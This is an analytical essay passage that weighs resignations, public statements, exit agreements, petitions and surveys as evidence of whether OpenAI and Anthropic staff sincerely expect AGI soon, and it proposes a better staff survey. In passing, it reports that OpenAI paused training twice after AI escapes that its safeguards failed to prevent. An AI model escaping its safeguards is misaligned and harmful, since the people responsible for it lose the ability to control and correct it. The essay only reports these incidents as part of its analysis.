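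Musk's lawyers were trying to prove that OpenAI's founders had broken a charitable promise, so they had little reason to search for private doubts about when AGI would arrive. The best-known exhibits include nothing like ExxonMobil's internal documents, which contradicted its advertisements, but this is only weak evidence that the founders had no such doubts. Many of the emails are eight to eleven years old, so we can't use them to learn what Brockman believed when he announced the AGI era in September 2026. They also reveal very little about people at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

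### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is more recent evidence. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still has shares in OpenAI, where he worked before.

Giving up shares is a smaller sacrifice for someone who thinks AI could kill everyone by 2030, because that person may never get to spend the money. This makes it a costly signal in Spence's sense, and good evidence of what Coxon believes. We have only his account of what his colleagues believe.

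Coxon's statement that his colleagues were sincere is some evidence that they were, because he was attacking the company and could have damaged it more by reporting that they scoffed at the danger in private. Suppose a departing critic would call colleagues sincere with probability 0.6 if they were, and 0.1 if they weren't. An observer who was 50 percent confident that they were sincere would become 86 percent confident. However, Coxon had a reason to exaggerate, because his warning is more frightening if the people building AI believe it too. If we raise the 0.1 to 0.25 for this, the observer reaches only 71 percent.

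A researcher who resigned from Anthropic said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he complained that the safety work was inadequate given the pressure of that race, but he did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he expected a company under such pressure to cut corners.

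*Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) describes an interview in which Coxon said colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". That is close to Amodei's public hunch of one to three years, so at least some Anthropic staff seem to talk about timelines among themselves much as Amodei does on podcasts.

### The replies from inside Anthropic

Two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly backed Coxon's account of what its staff believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, said that staff "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans.

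His personal estimate, a chance above 10 percent within a decade, also implies something about his timeline. If only transformative AI could kill everyone, then

chance it arrives within a decade = chance of extinction within a decade / chance of extinction if it arrives

If Hubinger thought extinction was 25 percent likely once transformative AI arrived, he would have to think AI of that kind was more than 40 percent likely to arrive within ten years. If he put the risk of extinction at 15 percent, he would have to think its arrival in that period was more than 67 percent likely. Either figure is compatible with expecting it in 2028 or in 2034.

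Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. That would be an odd way to market a company preparing to sell shares, although someone who believes the charge of "doom marketing" could say he was advertising how powerful Anthropic's models are.

Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, this counts against the idea that junior staff believe in the danger while their leaders only pretend to. But this is one manager's impression, and the pattern could also arise because Anthropic's earliest employees, many of them now senior, joined when the company recruited mostly from people who already worried about AI.

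### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. He had helped write the company's Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued that OpenAI releases systems and then strengthens safeguards when something goes wrong, but that advanced AI needs precautions like those in nuclear power and aviation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which he believes get larger as systems become more capable.

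OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It does pause, and had just ended its second pause. But its claim that it keeps models' capabilities within what it can safely manage is hard to accept, because both pauses followed escapes that its safeguards had failed to prevent.

Robinson mainly criticizes how OpenAI behaves. A company might release products by trial and error because it expected AGI in 2028 and was in a hurry, or because it expected only better chatbots and worked the way most software companies do. His account therefore makes OpenAI look careless, but it is weak evidence of when the company expects AGI.

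### What leavers say their employers believe

Testimony from a former employee that executives privately laughed at their own forecasts would be strong evidence of insincerity. Coxon said nearly the opposite about Anthropic. His remark about OpenAI is closer to an accusation of shallow belief, and he was not the first to make one. When Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) also quotes him as saying that the company was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of AGI. That could mean that OpenAI's leaders didn't really expect AGI, or that they expected it but considered products more urgent.

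Other departures have little to do with timelines. Tech Brew (2026) reports that the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put ads in ChatGPT. She worried about what the company might do with the private thoughts users had shared.

People who think an AI company's staff are wrong can still give evidence that the staff are sincere. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025, thinks language models alone will never match human intelligence. He complained after leaving that the people Meta had hired to build superintelligence were completely convinced by language models.

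None of these people says that their employer privately expects AGI much later than it claims. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who thinks AGI is distant has no emergency to warn the public about and can just take another job. If equal numbers of people who believe AGI is near and people who doubt it left, and 10 percent of the believers but only 1 percent of the doubters explained themselves in public, believers would account for 10 of every 11 public resignations.

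### Why insiders stay quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027", refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the rule after the press reported it.

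Current staff still have reasons to be careful about what they say. Bot Mutiny cites a report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, but colleagues who read about the dismissals will probably hesitate to talk to a journalist. Many Anthropic employees also have fortunes in company shares to protect.

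These pressures silence doubters more than believers. Saying that executives think AGI is 20 years away could badly damage a company's share price, while saying that the company is about to build something enormously powerful may not hurt it. An employee who knew that executives were deceiving investors could report them to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of penalties when they exceed $1 million. But the SEC keeps such reports confidential, so outsiders might not learn of one for years.

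### Petitions and polls

There seems to be no good public survey of when AI company employees expect transformative AI. The nearest substitute is the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which had more than 1,300 signatures by September, according to Nolan. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and it is one of at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements since 2023 (Fortune, 2026).

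People sign a petition only if they agree with it and are willing to say so. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 10,000 employees, so even if every signature had come from those two companies, only about 13 percent of their staff would have signed. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared their managers or never read it. Signatories also weren't asked for a date.

Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of AI. But AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, wherever they worked, and only about 17 percent replied. In a larger 2023 edition, the answers depended heavily on the wording. Respondents gave an even chance that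 machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the even chance of machines being able to do every occupation at 2116.

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how AI was changing their work, and some worried that it would eventually make them irrelevant. The results suggest that people inside the company take rapid automation seriously, but their employer was asking the questions, and it did not publish a distribution of the dates by which they expect it.

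### Savings and career plans

Employees' private plans could be good evidence of their beliefs because people rarely make such plans to impress investors, but the public evidence is limited to a few anecdotes. Nate Soares and Dan Hendrycks, who run organizations that warn about AI, told The Atlantic in 2025 that they saw little point in saving for retirement, though neither is an ordinary employee of an AI company. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew. People might make such career changes because they expect the world to change completely by 2028 or because they are tired of working in technology.

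Employees' retirement savings are also hard to interpret as evidence of their timelines. If an American employer adds 50 cents to each dollar saved, an employee who puts in $1,000 and withdraws everything on changing jobs would have $1,350 before income tax, after a 10 percent penalty for early withdrawal. Even someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2028 should therefore take the employer's money. Starting seven years of medical training would be better evidence of long timelines, because the time spent can't be recovered.

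### A survey that would help

A university could survey a random sample from the staff lists of all six companies and report the results for leaders, researchers and sales staff separately. It would describe one specific outcome, such as AI that can do any job a person does at a computer, and ask how likely it is to arrive by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. It could also ask what respondents have changed in their savings or careers because of these expectations.

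Separating leaders' beliefs from those of other staff matters because staff may believe things their leaders do not. A chief executive who privately doubted AGI would still want to hire people who believed in it, since they may work harder and accept more of their pay in shares.

In a staff survey, the response rate would matter more than the number of people who replied. If 30 percent of those invited replied, and 80 percent of them expected transformative AI by 2030, the true share could be anywhere from 24 to 94 percent, since nobody would know what the others thought. With a response rate of 80 percent, the range would narrow to 64 to 84 percent.

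For the most sensitive question, the survey could use a method called randomized response. It might ask, "Have you heard a senior leader privately give a date for AGI at least five years later than the company's public one?" Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. No single "yes" then incriminates anyone, but the researchers can still estimate the total:

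true share = (share answering yes − 0.5) / 0.5

If 60 percent answered "yes", about 20 percent of staff would have heard such a remark. With 400 replies, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, roughly twice that of a direct question. The survey would also have to ask who made the remark, at least by rank, because all 20 percent could have heard the same careless executive at a company meeting.
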